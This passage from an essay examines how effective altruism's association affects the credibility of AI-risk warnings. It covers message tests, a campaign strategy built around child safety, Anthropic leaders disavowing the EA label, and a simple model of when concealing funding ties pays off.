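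None of the messages came from a named speaker, so the results don't show whether the weakness of the messages about existential risk has anything to do with effective altruists. They do suggest that a more popular messenger wouldn't solve every problem. The admired general might hold the machine-shop owner's attention longer than the charity director would, but the owner could still care more about her employees' jobs than about a danger she finds hard to picture.

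The researchers, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, had a campaign in mind. They believe that the risk of extinction is real, and they hope that public anger about lost jobs or chatbots that harm children will lead to compulsory testing, independent audits and legal liability, which could also help prevent a catastrophe. They acknowledge that politicians might stop at parental controls. They also suggest psychological reasons why extinction warnings fail, such as people's reluctance to think about death, but admit that nobody has tested these directly for AI.

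Campaigning on children's safety isn't deceptive if one cares about it, and the researchers published their reasoning. But a parent who joins a campaign about chatbots may feel misled if she later learns that its organisers mainly wanted to prevent human extinction. That would be a second example of the bait-and-switch that Nirit Weiss-Blatt alleges. The organisers could avoid most of this problem by saying at the start that they worry about both children's safety and extinction.

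### Dropping the label

Anthropic's leaders have tried to distance themselves from effective altruism. Daniela Amodei said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." Curi and Caputo also quote Amanda Askell, a philosopher and early employee, who said that effective altruism was "not a theme of the organization". Dario Amodei has insisted in interviews that he is not a member, but the memo that circulated in the White House still included him.

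The denials may be sincere. Effective altruism has no leader and no agreed test of membership. One participant at its October 2026 conference in New York told AFP that it was based on values rather than identity. By that description, someone could share most of its ideas and truthfully say that he had never joined. But a listener judging whether a warning is independent will care less about what Amodei calls himself than about who funded his company and who influenced his thinking. Much of that is public, so a denial that doesn't acknowledge it can look evasive even when it is true.

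Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and presented the change as part of its work with a wider range of donors. Its old name hadn't mentioned effective altruism, so the change didn't remove a reference to it. The new name may make its grants harder for a casual reader to recognise, but it will not confuse an opponent who is tracing them, and journalists can add the old name in brackets.

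The movement's leaders chose to explain themselves. Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism told AFP that its ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them, and that he saw the attention as an opportunity to open up. He believes the movement is growing again, citing attendance at the New York conference. That turnout suggests the attacks haven't driven supporters away, but conference attendees are not the people he needs to win over.

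Whether a speaker gains by staying quiet about the movement depends on how likely the audience is to find out. Suppose that admitting the connection costs him a share *d* of his warning's effect. If he hides it, he loses nothing unless the listener discovers it, but then he loses a larger share *D*. With a probability *p* of discovery, hiding the connection costs him less only if:

p × D < d

If *d* is 25%, close to the loss in the ChatGPT experiment, and *D* is 60%, which is a guess, he gains by hiding it only when the chance of discovery is below about 42%. The charity director's chance might be that low on local radio, where few listeners have heard of effective altruism or will look him up. The chance is far higher for Anthropic, and for anyone who testifies before Congress while opponents are tracing the movement's grants.

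The formula counts only the speaker's own losses, but a listener who finds one hidden connection may start to suspect researchers who have none. She also needs to know about such connections to judge how independent several warnings are. An AI researcher with an undisclosed donor runs the same kind of risk as Rick Perry did with Merck's contributions.

A researcher can leave out a label without hiding a fact. If she has never considered herself an effective altruist, she doesn't need to introduce herself as one, and in the label tests, the public liked "AI safety" at least as well. She can still say who pays her when it is relevant. Most listeners won't recognise the funder's name, so the disclosure will probably do little to lower their trust in her, and those who do recognise it won't feel that she hid it.
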